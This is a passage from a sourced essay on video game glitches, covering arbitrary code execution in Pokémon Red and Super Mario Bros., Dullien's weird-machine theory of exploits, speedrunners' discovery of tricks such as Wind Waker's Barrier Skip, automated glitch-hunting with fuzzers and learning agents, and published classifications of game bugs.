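In *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game about collecting and training creatures, players can assemble instructions in the game's menus. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe in *Pokémon Plays Twitch* how they did this for the 2015 marathon. They reset the console during a save, which left the player with 255 Pokémon. The menu for reordering Pokémon then reached far past the end of the list, and swapping two entries exchanged the contents of two pieces of memory. One swap gave the player 255 items.

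The game stores an item as two bytes, one for its type and one for its quantity, so throwing away some of an item lowers the second byte by a chosen amount. By throwing things away and swapping entries, the team turned existing data into a short program that reads the controller. They had to take care because some of these items can't be thrown away and others crash the game when it tries to display them. The short program loaded a larger one, and after several more steps the team controlled the SNES that the Game Boy cartridge was plugged into and used it to display messages from people watching the marathon online.

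Bulbapedia's *Arbitrary code execution* describes this use of a small first program as common in the Pokémon games. Players often have little control over the memory the processor first jumps to, so they put just enough code there to send it to memory that is easier to fill, as Masterjun did with the switch.

### Weird machines

Computer security researchers study the same process in ordinary software. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an exploit as a program for a "weird machine", an unintended computer inside the targeted software. The attacker looks for parts of the software that change its memory in response to inputs, reduces them to simple operations that work reliably, and combines these operations into a program. In *Pokémon Red*, throwing an item away subtracts from a byte and reordering Pokémon moves data. The team used these menu commands as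 a programming language, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

According to Bratus and colleagues, a working exploit is also a kind of proof, because it shows that the software can perform a computation that someone assumed it could not.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien turns these ideas into definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts by observing that nobody can say what a bug is without saying what the program should have done. The intended finite-state machine is the one the developers had in mind. It has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for every state and input. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer.

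Dullien divides the computer's possible states into three groups. Sane states represent a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur while the program moves from one sane state to another, and they always lead to the intended result, whatever the user does next. All other states are weird. Mario's brief overlap with a wall is weird rather than transitory, because the player's steering can determine which side he comes out on.

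A weird machine results when the program keeps applying its normal rules to a weird state. The attacker's inputs are its instructions. To exploit a program, the attacker chooses a suitable sane state, moves the program from there into a weird one, and then sends inputs that violate a security property. A security property is a statement in the specification, about states, inputs and outputs, that the intended machine always satisfies.

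### What Dullien proves safe

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. When someone submits a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords have 32 binary digits, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. The security property requires that an attacker who sends *n* messages have at most an *n* in 2^32 chance of obtaining someone else's secret.

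He then lets the attacker stop the program once, at any moment, and flip a single bit of memory anywhere except in the processor's registers.

One version of the server uses linked lists, in which each pair is stored with the location of the next. The attacker stores a few pairs of his own and flips a bit to raise one of these locations by one. The program then misreads the next pair, treating its secret as a password and the location after it as a secret. The attacker stored that secret himself, so he can submit it as the password. The program then deletes the misread pair, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. He submits that number and receives the victim's secret.

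The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from beginning to end. Suppose the attacker flips a bit in a stored password. If he knew the password, he could have retrieved the pair and stored it again with the altered password, without the flip. If he didn't know it, he doesn't know the altered one either. Dullien goes through every possible flip like this. Some lead to weird states, such as two pairs having the same password, but those states give the attacker nothing useful. The flip helps him no more than 10,000 additional messages would, raising his chance of success by about 0.0002 percentage points.

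The proof covers a single flip in a program of 45 lines and assumes the program is secure without the flip. Dullien expects most real programs to be exploitable if the attacker has enough time. Still, the two versions do the same job, and storing the data differently was enough to make one of them safe.

The imaginary computer in this example stores its instructions separately from its data, so the attacker can't do what Masterjun did but can still exploit the linked lists. TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes an equivalent in *Super Mario World*. The player drops Yoshi into a pit at the right moment, which makes the game record that Yoshi's mouth holds an object in a slot that doesn't exist. When the game then writes to that slot, it changes the game mode instead. The credits start, and the processor has executed only the game's own program.

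Attackers usually take over the processor even so. Dullien suggests this is because a weird machine is awkward to program and its instructions are hard to work out, while the processor comes with a manual. The Pokémon team worked with items only until they had a program that could read the controller.

### How well the games fit

Dullien's account of how an exploit proceeds fits the games closely, and it covers glitches without ACE as well.

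| Part of the definition | Credits warp of 2013 | Warp zone in World 1-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sane state | The player fills slots and positions objects | The player brings Mario to the wall of the warp zone |
| Entering a weird state | The game creates an object of an unused type | Mario reaches the pipes before the game updates the warp zone's number |
| Programming the weird machine | The processor executes button presses | The player chooses one of three pipes |
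| Violating a security property | The credits appear before Mario has defeated Bowser | Mario reaches World 5 or World 36 |

The last row is the weak point because Nintendo published no security properties for its games. One reasonable guess is that the credits should appear only after Mario defeats Bowser, but speedrunners who compete to reach the credits by any means don't treat that as a rule. The property is even less clear for the run that loaded *Pong*. A bank can say what its software must never do, but that is harder to say for a game whose owner harms nobody by making it behave strangely at home.

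It can be just as hard to tell whether a state is weird. The code of *Super Mario 64* doesn't limit Mario's backward speed, so it doesn't show whether the speeds that lead to the parallel universes were part of the intended machine.

A competing definition avoids guessing at intentions. In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) compare the source code that programmers write with the machine code that a compiler produces from it. In their account, an exploit makes the machine code do something that no interaction at the level of the source code could produce. This fits *Ocarina of Time*, whose programmers used C, a language that gives no meaning to a write to an object that no longer exists. The definition is less suited to *Super Mario World*, because its programmers wrote in assembly language, which corresponds almost line by line to machine code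 and so leaves hardly any gap between the two levels. It would also exclude the Minus World, where the program itself differs from what the designers wanted.

Both theories are more useful for judging repairs than for deciding what counts as a glitch. Dullien recommends measures that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, rather than measures that block one way of exploiting them. By that standard, removing the ceiling bricks from the arcade version of *Super Mario Bros.* was a poor repair, and rejecting every world number above 8 would have been a better one. Modern processors can block the execution of data, which would have prevented the runs that use object positions or controller data as instructions, but would not have stopped *Ocarina of Time* players from redirecting the game to its own routines. Bratus and colleagues report that attackers on ordinary computers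 were getting around this protection in the same way by 1997.

It is much harder to tell beforehand which bugs are dangerous. Dullien lists several that much of the security community considered harmless until someone exploited them. Similarly, in 2007, *Ocarina of Time* players saw a carried object behave oddly, but nothing came of it. In October 2019, a player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that his boomerang was carrying a door instead of the original object. By then, players had tools for examining the game's memory in detail, and about a month later they had arbitrary code execution.

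## How players find exploits, and a search that experts thought hopeless

Someone has to see a game behave unexpectedly and someone has to explain why, as with the boomerang that carried a door. These can be different people, and the explanation can come years later.

ZeldaSpeedRuns keeps a dated history of discoveries in *The Wind Waker* (2002), a Zelda game for Nintendo's GameCube console. In August 2007, a player mentioned in a forum post that Link can hover in the air after losing the last of his health, but nobody took notice. In June 2010, another player made Link jump out of his boat into lava while repeatedly pressing a button, and Link hovered. This time someone else reproduced it, and within five days players had used it to skip two dungeon keys and two boss fights.

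People who replay one game for years see rare accidents, but mostly along the route they have settled on. Randomizers, modified copies of a game that shuffle its items or doors, push them off that route. A player found one *Wind Waker* glitch by accident in a randomizer in June 2021, and the community could repeat it a day later. Players also borrow tricks from other games, since games often share code. A sliding trick that sped up tool-assisted runs of *The Wind Waker* came from *Skyward Sword*, a later Zelda game.

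### What the tools add

Saved states let a player return to the same frame hundreds of times and try something slightly different each time. Cook, Charity and colleagues point out in *We Call This Controller Skip* (2025) that people who build tool-assisted runs this way find exploits that normal play would not reveal. Some of these are too precise for human hands, at least at first. One of the boss skips of 2010 needed a turbo controller, which presses a button automatically at high speed, and no runner managed the skip on a console without a turbo controller until 2015. Saved states help less with a glitch that nobody has thought to look for, because the player still chooses which moment to save.

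A memory viewer helps players trace odd behavior to its cause by showing which bytes change when it happens, but it shows only what the game is doing at that moment. A disassembly, or source code that players have rebuilt from the finished program, also shows what the game could do in situations nobody has seen, but not whether a player can cause them. A contributor to a TASVideos forum quoted an example from someone who had exploited a different Nintendo 64 game and then looked quickly through the rebuilt source of *Super Mario 64*. That person found a place where the game would write outside the intended memory if one sound setting was too large, but gave up trying to exploit it.

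Players also write small programs to search for exploits. In 2024, a script by the *Wind Waker* player TrogWW helped others find a series of places where holding a bomb pushes Link through a wall. Some of them made a trick from two years earlier easier to do.

### The jump that nobody could repeat

Even good tools may not reveal the cause of a glitch that nobody can repeat. In 2013, a *Super Mario 64* player called DOTA_Teabag was climbing through a level set inside a clock when Mario suddenly shot up through the floor to a higher platform. Another player, pannenkoek2012, offered $1,000 to anyone who could make it happen again. Nobody could, but changing a single bit of Mario's height in memory produced almost the same jump. IFLScience's *Radiation From Space May Have Helped A Super Mario Speedrunner Save Time* gives the change as 11000101 to 11000100.

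Flipping the last digit in this byte has a large effect because the height is a floating-point number, and the byte holds its sign and most of its exponent. The flip divided the height by four. Mario's height was negative, so he went up. A height of -4,000, for example, would have become -1,000.

Forward and colleagues mention this case as the probable effect of a cosmic ray, and PC Gamer's *Rampant space particles might be behind eight-year-old Mario speedrun glitch* helped to spread that explanation. But the player who reproduced the jump by changing the bit called the idea "a bit far-fetched", according to IFLScience. He thought some part of the game might be treating the height as a whole number and subtracting from it. Subtracting one from 11000101 gives 11000100, the same result as changing the bit.

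Players who know the rebuilt source code have since rejected both explanations. One of them wrote in the TASVideos discussion that people had spent many hundreds of hours looking for the jump in the code, and that ruling out a software cause had been one of the main reasons for rebuilding it. He also rejected the popular theory that the cartridge was tilted, because tilting has different and easily recognizable effects. He suspected either a defect in the console or an electrical disturbance that corrupted data on its way from the cartridge. Another speedrunner's console is prone to similar jumps, but somebody who bought DOTA_Teabag's console found nothing wrong with its processor.

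A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone understood the code well enough to rule out a glitch. He knew of only one attempt to recreate the run's inputs frame by frame, and he said it had covered about 30 of 300 frames. IFLScience, however, reports that players copied the exact inputs without success. The hardware explanation is the most plausible because the people who have read the most code found no other, but nobody has demonstrated it.

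### Barrier Skip

In *The Wind Waker*, Link visits a sunken kingdom to fetch a sword. A magical barrier there blocks a bridge that leads toward the end of the game. The barrier is very high, and the space behind it knocks Link back out. A player who got past it could skip much of the game, including a long hunt for the pieces of a relic called the Triforce.

ZeldaSpeedRuns dates the first progress to June 2010, when a player got behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls. In 2012, another player tested a theory that involved a fake death. In May 2016, the player dragonbane0 proposed getting the game to unload the barrier from memory. According to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*, the bounty for a successful skip had by then reached at least $800, and there had been many fake videos.

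The fakes made it harder to recognize a real success. In August 2016, a runner called Girtana1 posted a video from the game's high-definition remake that showed Link on the far side of the barrier but not how he got there. Viewers were so skeptical that Girtana1 took it down. LinkOscuro then broke through in the same version, using a glitch that lets Link build up enormous speed. Neither runner could say exactly what he had done. In 2017, Girtana1 got through again while running software that recorded every button press. Other runners used that record to work out a fairly consistent method, which Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* describes as lining up with a nearby wall and sliding into the barrier at high speed.

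The GameCube original lacks the speed glitch, so its players had to wait. On June 27, 2019, someone found a way to get an arrow stuck in Link's hand. Five days later, another player repeated the glitch and saw that it could fill the game's memory quickly. On July 5, dragonbane0 used it to perform the skip. According to Kotaku Australia, Link fires arrows inside the castle until the memory has no room for other objects. The arrows stay in memory when he goes outside, so the barrier is missing and he walks across the bridge.

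Dragonbane0's 2016 proposal was close to the eventual solution, but he lacked a quick way to use up the memory. A player who had been investigating arrows found one. When the skip appeared, the record for the original game was 3 hours 48 minutes. By the end of July it was 1 hour 15 minutes, because runners soon found other obstacles that also disappeared when the memory was full.

### A crash in the sequel

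*Wind Waker* players believed that Barrier Skip might exist, but hardly anyone expected arbitrary code execution in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, one of the most thoroughly studied video games.

On March 13, 2025, a casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick was playing *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, on a Nintendo Switch. The game crashed in the last level, and he posted the clip online. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* quotes him later asking, "How the hell did I do that?"

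The clip went unnoticed for two weeks. On March 28, a player called Simplistic6502 found it in a chat group for NES programmers and investigated the cause. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) traces the glitch to the routine that creates Bowser and the long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs. Bowser and the firebar each take up two entity slots. If only one slot is free, the game searches for a second beyond the end of the list and writes to the first byte there that contains a zero.

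The first time this happens, the write lands in an unused byte and does no harm. The second time, it can land in the list of enemy types and change a green Koopa, a kind of turtle, from type zero to a number that belongs to no enemy. When the game looks up the routine for that number, the processor jumps into working memory, close to the bytes that hold the controller's buttons. From there, the player can send the processor to the game's ending.

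The team submitted a finished run on April 1, four days after Simplistic6502 had seen the clip. The trick saves a modest amount of time because it works only in the final level. In *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) later improved the run by nine frames and reported that it was 19.25 seconds faster than the fastest ordinary tool-assisted run. The exploit also works in *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a 1986 promotional version with nearly the same last level. 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025) submitted a run of that version in December, *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690*.

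The original *Super Mario Bros.* contains the same faulty routine. But alexyweb and colleagues wrote in April that none of its levels had a layout that would let a glitched enemy appear, and that the cartridge would probably crash even if one did.

### Seven months of dead ends

threecreepio, who had found the method for ending the sequel, decided to check anyway. "I was confident that it was of course not possible," he wrote afterward. He chose the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from disks. The kind of interrupt that would crash the cartridge does no such damage there. In the disk version's Minus World, the game also reads part of its own program as a list of enemies.

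His first idea, in late March, was a glitch with a vine that shifts which enemies appear in underwater levels. It did nothing useful in the Minus World, but it made him notice how many enemies were there. He built a modified copy of the game to look through the level data and found several Bowsers, some surrounded by Koopas, which was almost exactly what the exploit in the sequel required.

From April to October, threecreepio kept returning to the problem and giving up again. He tried every combination of enemies he could get to appear, from different starting points and with different delays. The Minus World is underwater, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and they don't turn around when they bump into each other, so he had few ways to move them. Some Bowsers were too far into the level to reach before time ran out. The Koopas did not appear when he needed them.

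At the end of the year, he began describing his problems to other players. On Christmas Day 2025, this led to a group chat with Lain, Simplistic6502 and Kosmic, a well-known speedrunner who was planning a video on the subject. Simplistic6502 recalled that for a while he saw no hope either, and the group spent whole sessions going over the ways the exploit was close but impossible.

During one of these conversations, threecreepio and Kosmic were complaining that the level's only Goomba would not walk to the right. If it did, it would fill the last free slot. Then threecreepio remembered that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once the player has beaten the game. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, and this one starts high in the air, so if Mario waits on the right side of the screen, it lands and walks right, up to Bowser.

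### From a beetle to the graphics chip

The beetle supplied the overflow, but without a Koopa the list of enemy types had no zero to overwrite. Two unused bytes also lay in the way, and the level had only enough Bowsers for two attempts. Luckily, Bowser, unlike a firebar, also overwrites the type of the slot he spills into, so the first one fills both unused bytes at once. The second changes the byte that records what Mario is doing, such as jumping or climbing.

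Simplistic6502 noticed that one possible value of this byte makes the game read past the end of its list of movement routines. This route corrupted Mario, so it didn't need a glitched enemy, which the April write-up had correctly ruled out.

Unfortunately, the processor now jumped to the registers of the graphics chip, which the two chips use to exchange data. The values it reads there depend on what the graphics chip is doing at that instant. threecreepio doubted that any emulator reproduced this accurately enough to trust, and he spent some time looking for another way to use the beetle.

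Meanwhile, a programmer called 100th_Coin had been writing tests to help people build more accurate emulators. One test reads a particular graphics register at every moment while the console draws one line of the picture. He heard Kosmic say in a livestream that the exploit was very close but not possible, and he messaged to ask for details instead of waiting for the video. The processor was reading the same register he had been studying.

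He worked out that the register returns, at this moment, the vertical position of a nearby Blooper, a squid whose height the player can influence. The next two registers return the same value. The player could therefore make the processor execute one instruction of three identical bytes. A byte has only 256 values, so 100th_Coin had his emulator try them all and found about 20 that wrote somewhere useful.

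That would have achieved much less on a cartridge, where the program is in read-only memory. The disk version copies its program into ordinary memory, where a stray write can change the game's instructions. threecreepio checked each option against the disassembly to see what it would break. The most promising one damaged the routine that scrolls the screen and sent the processor through working memory to within 20 bytes of the controller data, but he found no way to make it reach that data.

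Simplistic6502 then pointed out that the player could be Luigi. The position of the write depends partly on a value that is 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi, so playing as Luigi would move the write one byte further on. One of the new targets was in the routine that handles power-ups. With that byte changed, a mushroom that finished rising from its block sent the processor to just before the controller data, and this time nothing stopped the processor from reaching that data. Fifteen minutes after trying the new target, threecreepio had arbitrary code execution.

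Simplistic6502 worked out the quickest way to use it to end the game. HappyLee, an expert on fast runs of the game, redid the trip through the Minus World and learned the processor's instructions to save two more frames. Kosmic played the result back on real hardware at least three times. It doesn't always work, partly because the clocks of the processor and the graphics chip line up in one of four ways, at random, when the console is switched on. In one of these alignments, the processor reads a different value from the register. The graphics chip in many older consoles can't return a value from this register at all.

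### What they had lacked

The team announced the result around April 1, 2026. One reader on the TASVideos forum joked about the belief that the game was "too well studied to have ACE hiding in it".

Much of the information needed was already available. Anyone who has finished the game can see the beetles, and the disassembly showed the faulty routine. The rest was specialized. Few people knew what that graphics register returns in the middle of a line, and 100th_Coin had only recently measured it. He had no reason to apply this to Mario until he heard Kosmic describe the problem, and threecreepio had no reason to ask about the graphics chip until his work on the beetle led him to it. Simplistic6502 knew which value Luigi would change, but that mattered only once there was a list of possible writes to shift.

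The searchers called the exploit impossible based on the routes they knew, and they were mostly right about those routes. One person's seven months of careful work had made the conclusion look stronger, but nearly all of that work had gone into rearranging the same enemies to reproduce the exploit from the sequel.

Much of the coverage omitted that the exploit works only on the disk version. Kotaku declared ACE "officially possible in SMB1" without mentioning disks, as did Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*. The headline of HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* predicted broken speedrun records, but setting up the exploit takes longer than beating the game normally. The only ACE so far on the cartridge version requires another game. According to TASVideos, 100th_Coin had earlier prepared the console's memory in *Super Mario Bros.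 3* and swapped in the original partway through, using an emulator he had modified to do this.

### Searching automatically

In the Mario search, a machine could finish only the loop over 256 values on its own. Researchers and companies have tried to automate more of the work.

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of varied inputs and keeps the ones that make it do something new. "New" usually means reaching code that has not run before. This is little help in a platform game, where much the same code runs whether Mario is at the start of a level or near its end. *Ijon* (2020) describes how a human analyst can add short notes to the program marking values for the fuzzer to track, such as Mario's position. With these notes, a fuzzer can play through levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Later fuzzers select the values automatically, based on how the values change during a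 first run.

Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, used Super Mario Bros. as a demonstration. By Antithesis' account, its system passed through walls and reached the Minus World. It also found a bug in a fan-made version with much harder levels the first time it played them. Players already knew about the Minus World, but the system found it again by playing the game.

Game studios are more interested in testing games before release. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built test players for the publisher Electronic Arts that learn by trial and error and get their reward for going somewhere unusual. The program keeps a list of visited points at least 5 meters apart and counts the visits to each. The reward for reaching a point is

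0.5 × (1 − visits / 500),

so a new place earns almost 0.5, and one with 500 visits earns nothing. Each attempt lasts a minute of game time. The next one starts from a point already on the list, preferably one with few visits, so the agents don't have to repeat the whole journey every time.

The researchers tried this on a map 500 meters square, with climbable walls, elevators and chains of jumps. With 320 agents playing at once, the program covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that pressed buttons at random reached only the easy areas, even though they had the same choice of starting points. Designers can also mark a boundary, and the program records the path of any agent that crosses it. One path led out through a wall segment whose collision box the researchers had removed on purpose.

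That test shows the method can find a known kind of hole. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar result, in which an agent trying to reach a destination learned to take a shortcut through a wall that was missing its collision mesh. According to the paper, it helps that such agents are not guided by how people are supposed to play the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for exploits in the hockey game *NHL 26* by training agents that score goals in as many different ways as possible.

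An automated tester also needs some way to recognize a bug. Crossing a boundary is easy to detect, but most glitches are harder. Wuji, a system that combines learning agents with evolutionary search, relies on four kinds of check that its developers derived from 1,349 real bugs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in two commercial combat games and that the games' developers confirmed them. The checks still limit Wuji to kinds of misbehavior that people already know how to describe.

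Speedrunners often look for glitches that such checks would miss because they don't harm ordinary players. Cook and colleagues made a first attempt at finding these automatically, using a practice version of *Celeste Classic*, a small platform game. Their target was a known trick called the spike jump. Spikes kill the player only if she is moving toward them, so she can jump up through them from below, stand on them and jump again. The program generated lists of random button presses, changing the buttons every fifth frame, and scored the results. It soon found the spike jump without any planning or learning.

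Cook and colleagues say this isn't glitch hunting, because they knew the trick, built the test around it and could tell when the program had succeeded. To find a second way across the spikes, they would have to rule out the first, which is difficult because the same trick can appear with different timing or mixed with useless button presses. They could reward only solutions faster than the known one, or give the program situations that nobody knows how to beat.

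They also point out that researchers often remove the places where glitches occur. Agents in a well-known Mario competition choose their buttons 25 times per second, which is too slow for a trick that depends on a single frame of the original game. Agents in a *Pac-Man* competition played a researcher's imitation of the game, so they could never have reached the famous broken screen at the end of the real one. In *Resident Evil 7*, speedrunners repeatedly open the settings menu to change the frame rate, and the researchers know of no game-playing agent that has had access to such a menu.

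The Mario exploit of 2026 would be hard for any of these systems to find. A program would need an emulator accurate enough to reproduce what the graphics chip does in the middle of drawing a line. It would then have to finish the game once, return to the Minus World as Luigi and lead a beetle to Bowser, with no sign of progress on the screen until the last steps.

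## What classifying hundreds of glitches has shown

Anyone who builds an automated tester like Wuji needs a list of the kinds of bug to expect, and researchers have published several since 2007. These lists sort glitches by what appears on the screen, their presumed cause, what players do with them, or the programming error behind them.

The same glitch can be classified in very different ways. The wall moonwalk, for example, takes Mario through a wall. A viewer sees him in a place he shouldn't be able to reach, while a speedrunner sees a way to skip part of a level. The cause could be an odd maneuver the designers didn't expect, but a programmer would blame the routine that pushes Mario out of walls.

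### Sorting by appearance

In *What Went Wrong* (2010), Chris Lewis, Jim Whitehead and Noah Wardrip-Fruin built their list mainly from videos that players had uploaded to YouTube. Backus (2025) explains in *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games* that YouTube offered far more examples than a single study could collect. Lewis and his colleagues also used software engineering terms to separate each bug into a fault (the mistake in the program), an error (the wrong internal state that results) and a failure (the wrong behavior that somebody notices). The categories on their list describe failures, such as the endless underwater level in the Minus World, where the fault is a lookup that accepts any number and the error is a world number of 36.

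The main division is between temporal and non-temporal failures. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with Mario. If he jumps higher than the game should allow, the failure is non-temporal, because a single frame shows the error. If he jumps to a normal height and stays there, the failure is temporal, because each frame looks right on its own and the error is visible only across several frames. An automated tester therefore has to keep a history of the game to notice temporal failures.

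In *We'll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) found the list too short when they tried to apply its 11 types to 12,122 bug fixes announced in update notes for 30 popular PC games. They had to add nine more types, including crashes, sound problems and exploits. In their view, a list based mostly on videos misses errors that are hard to see, such as a wrong value in a variable that the game never displays. That doesn't explain why the list left out crashes, which are easy to notice and accounted for 580 of the fixes.

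Butt and colleagues identified 63 categories from 189 sources, including developers' accounts of finished projects. They found only one academic study that dealt with sound bugs, but the developers' accounts supplied enough examples for five categories of them. In *Know Your Bugs* (2024), Coppola, Fulcini and Strada started from research on automated testing and listed 26 types of issue. The lists differ largely because they draw on different sources.

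Exploits were among the three rarest types in the update notes. When Truelove and colleagues surveyed 47 developers about how badly each type harms a game, only crashes and problems with players' actions got more "strongly agree" answers than exploits. Yet fixes for exploits were the least likely to appear in urgent updates, and the researchers could not say why.

A list of symptoms helps a tester recognize a bug, but it is less useful to a programmer who wants to prevent one. Mario can end up on the wrong side of a wall because a designer misplaced it, because the game pushed him the wrong way, or because he moved too fast for the collision checks, and each cause needs a different repair.

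### Sorting by cause or by use

In *Creative Uses of Software Errors* (2007), Wilma Alice Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge collected 751 glitches from 155 games and looked for their causes. According to Forward and colleagues, the Bainbridges used ten codes in three groups to assign causes to 580 of the glitches, leaving 23 percent unexplained. Some of the codes are very general. "Bad code" covers every sort of programming error, and "bizarre maneuver" describes what the player did to trigger a glitch without naming the mistake that made it possible.

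Newman (2019), in *Wrong Warping, Sequence Breaking, and Running through Code*, studied what speedrunners do with *Ocarina of Time*. Groß and colleagues summarize the three activities he distinguishes:

- **Hidden affordances:** players get more out of mechanics that the designers intended. Link, for example, moves faster when he walks backward.
- **Exploiting inconsistencies:** players take advantage of programming errors, for instance to pass through a wall.
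- **Manipulation and reconstruction:** players use their knowledge of the code to connect distant parts of the game or change its data. One technique adds items to Link's inventory by using the numbers that identify items inside the program.

Newman concedes that designers' intentions are hard to establish, and he relies on official documents where he can. Groß and colleagues treat the last two activities as glitches. The games scholar Martin Ricksand argues that earlier definitions of a "glitchless" run allow either too much or too little. He would permit any technique that is consistent with what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues object that some technical glitches have no effect in that world, and that what is true in a story depends partly on its audience.

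Newman's scheme shows how far players have moved away from the intended game and how much they need to know about its code. It does not cover glitches that have no use, such as the drifting log in *Super Mario 64*.

### The errors behind 237 Mario glitches

Forward and colleagues sorted 237 glitches by programming error. They took the glitches from Super Mario Wiki's lists for *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Bros. 3*, *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. For each one, they looked for an entry that would explain it in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of programming errors that can lead to software flaws, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Where no entry fit, they invented a code. They ended up with 32 codes, including seven new ones.

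They grouped the codes according to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2005 computer security scheme that has eight groups despite its name. Six of the groups contained glitches.

| Group | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario Bros. 3* | *Super Mario World* | *Super Mario 64* | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 | 22 | 14 | 62 | 107 (45%) |
| Handling of exceptional situations | 4 | 11 | 6 | 25 | 46 (19%) |
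| Input and memory | 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 21 (9%) |
| Environment (here, level layout) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of other program parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time and state errors are the largest group. They include the most common code, incomplete cleanup, which covers 32 glitches. One example is the invisible vine that Mario climbs after dying on a real one. *Super Mario 64* strongly influences the total because it supplies almost half of the glitches. Time and state errors make up 37 percent of the glitches in the three 2D games.

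Input and memory errors include lookups past the end of a table and numbers too large for the space that holds them. According to the paper's text, this group makes up a third of all glitches, but the counts in its table come to 18 percent overall, or 30 percent for the 2D games alone.

The counts don't measure how much a player can do with a glitch. Only ten of the 237 glitches involve reading or writing past the end of a piece of memory, but this kind of error let players run arbitrary code in *The Lost Levels*.

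Two of the eight groups are empty. One is for security features, such as passwords and encryption, which these games did not have. The other is for errors in how a program keeps its parts separate. Forward and colleagues suspect that some glitches belong there but that nobody could tell without reading the code.

### Why memory errors became rarer

Input and memory errors account for half of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.*, 28 percent in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, 14 percent in *Super Mario World* and 5 percent in *Super Mario 64*. Over the same four games, the share of time and state errors rises from 28 to 54 percent.

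Forward and colleagues suggest that the programmers became more experienced. Toshihiko Nakago worked on all three 2D games, and most of the errors in the shrinking group are basic. The games also became much larger, and a larger program has more state to keep consistent. *Super Mario Bros.* has just over 8,000 lines of instructions, while players' reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has more than 600,000 lines of code.

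They also credit a change of programming language, and write that Nintendo would have used C for both *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. For *Super Mario World*, this is almost certainly wrong. Retro Reversing's *Original Super Mario Kart Source Code (Gigaleak)* describes leaked files from Nintendo's development of another SNES game, and they contain assembly source. IsoFrieze (2018) also published *Super Mario World*'s program in assembly language in *SMW Disassembly X*, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can convert a compiled C program into assembly. Data Crystal's *Super Mario World (SNES)* lists a PC version, but that is a reimplementation from 2023, so it doesn't show how Nintendo wrote the original.

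The share of memory errors therefore halved between *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World* without a change of language. C could have helped only with the later drop, and it would not have helped much, because it doesn't stop a program from reading past the end of a table. Nintendo wrote *Ocarina of Time* in C, and players still overwrote its instructions with Link's angle.

### Seven kinds that the catalogue lacked

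The new codes cover 58 glitches, about 24 percent of the total.

| New code | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario jumps onto the castle roof in *Super Mario 64* |
| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | Mario enters a pipe and then loses a life for having run too far ahead |
| Entity limit | 9 | All entity slots are full, and a dangerous plant is invisible |
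| State exit too early | 5 | Mario jumps off a turtle shell at once, and the level's music starts again |
| Incorrectly shared behavior | 5 | A flying bullet behaves like a lift |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | The wall moonwalk |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops when it scrolls off the screen |

Forward and colleagues think most of these could occur in other software too. Ordinary programs also run out of space, for example, and the CWE has entries for that. But ordinary software usually slows down or runs out of memory as a result, whereas a game leaves out an enemy or part of a level and keeps running, and a speedrunner can walk through the gap.

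Bad boundaries are more specific to games, because they are mistakes in level layout and most software has no character moving through a space. Forward and colleagues find similar categories in both older lists, where Lewis and his coauthors have "invalid position" and the Bainbridges have "model discrepancy". They take this as a sign that the problem is common in games and probably deserves a CWE entry. The lists agree less than they seem to, though, since an object can get into an invalid position for many reasons besides a badly drawn boundary.

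They also see a match between "bizarre maneuver", Lewis's "artificial stupidity" and their own codes for odd behavior in unusual situations. This match is harder to accept because players can see artificial stupidity without doing anything bizarre. Butt and colleagues use the term for computer-controlled characters that act foolishly, like the dinosaurs in *Trespasser*, which twitched on the spot while switching between activities.

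### When the program has no error

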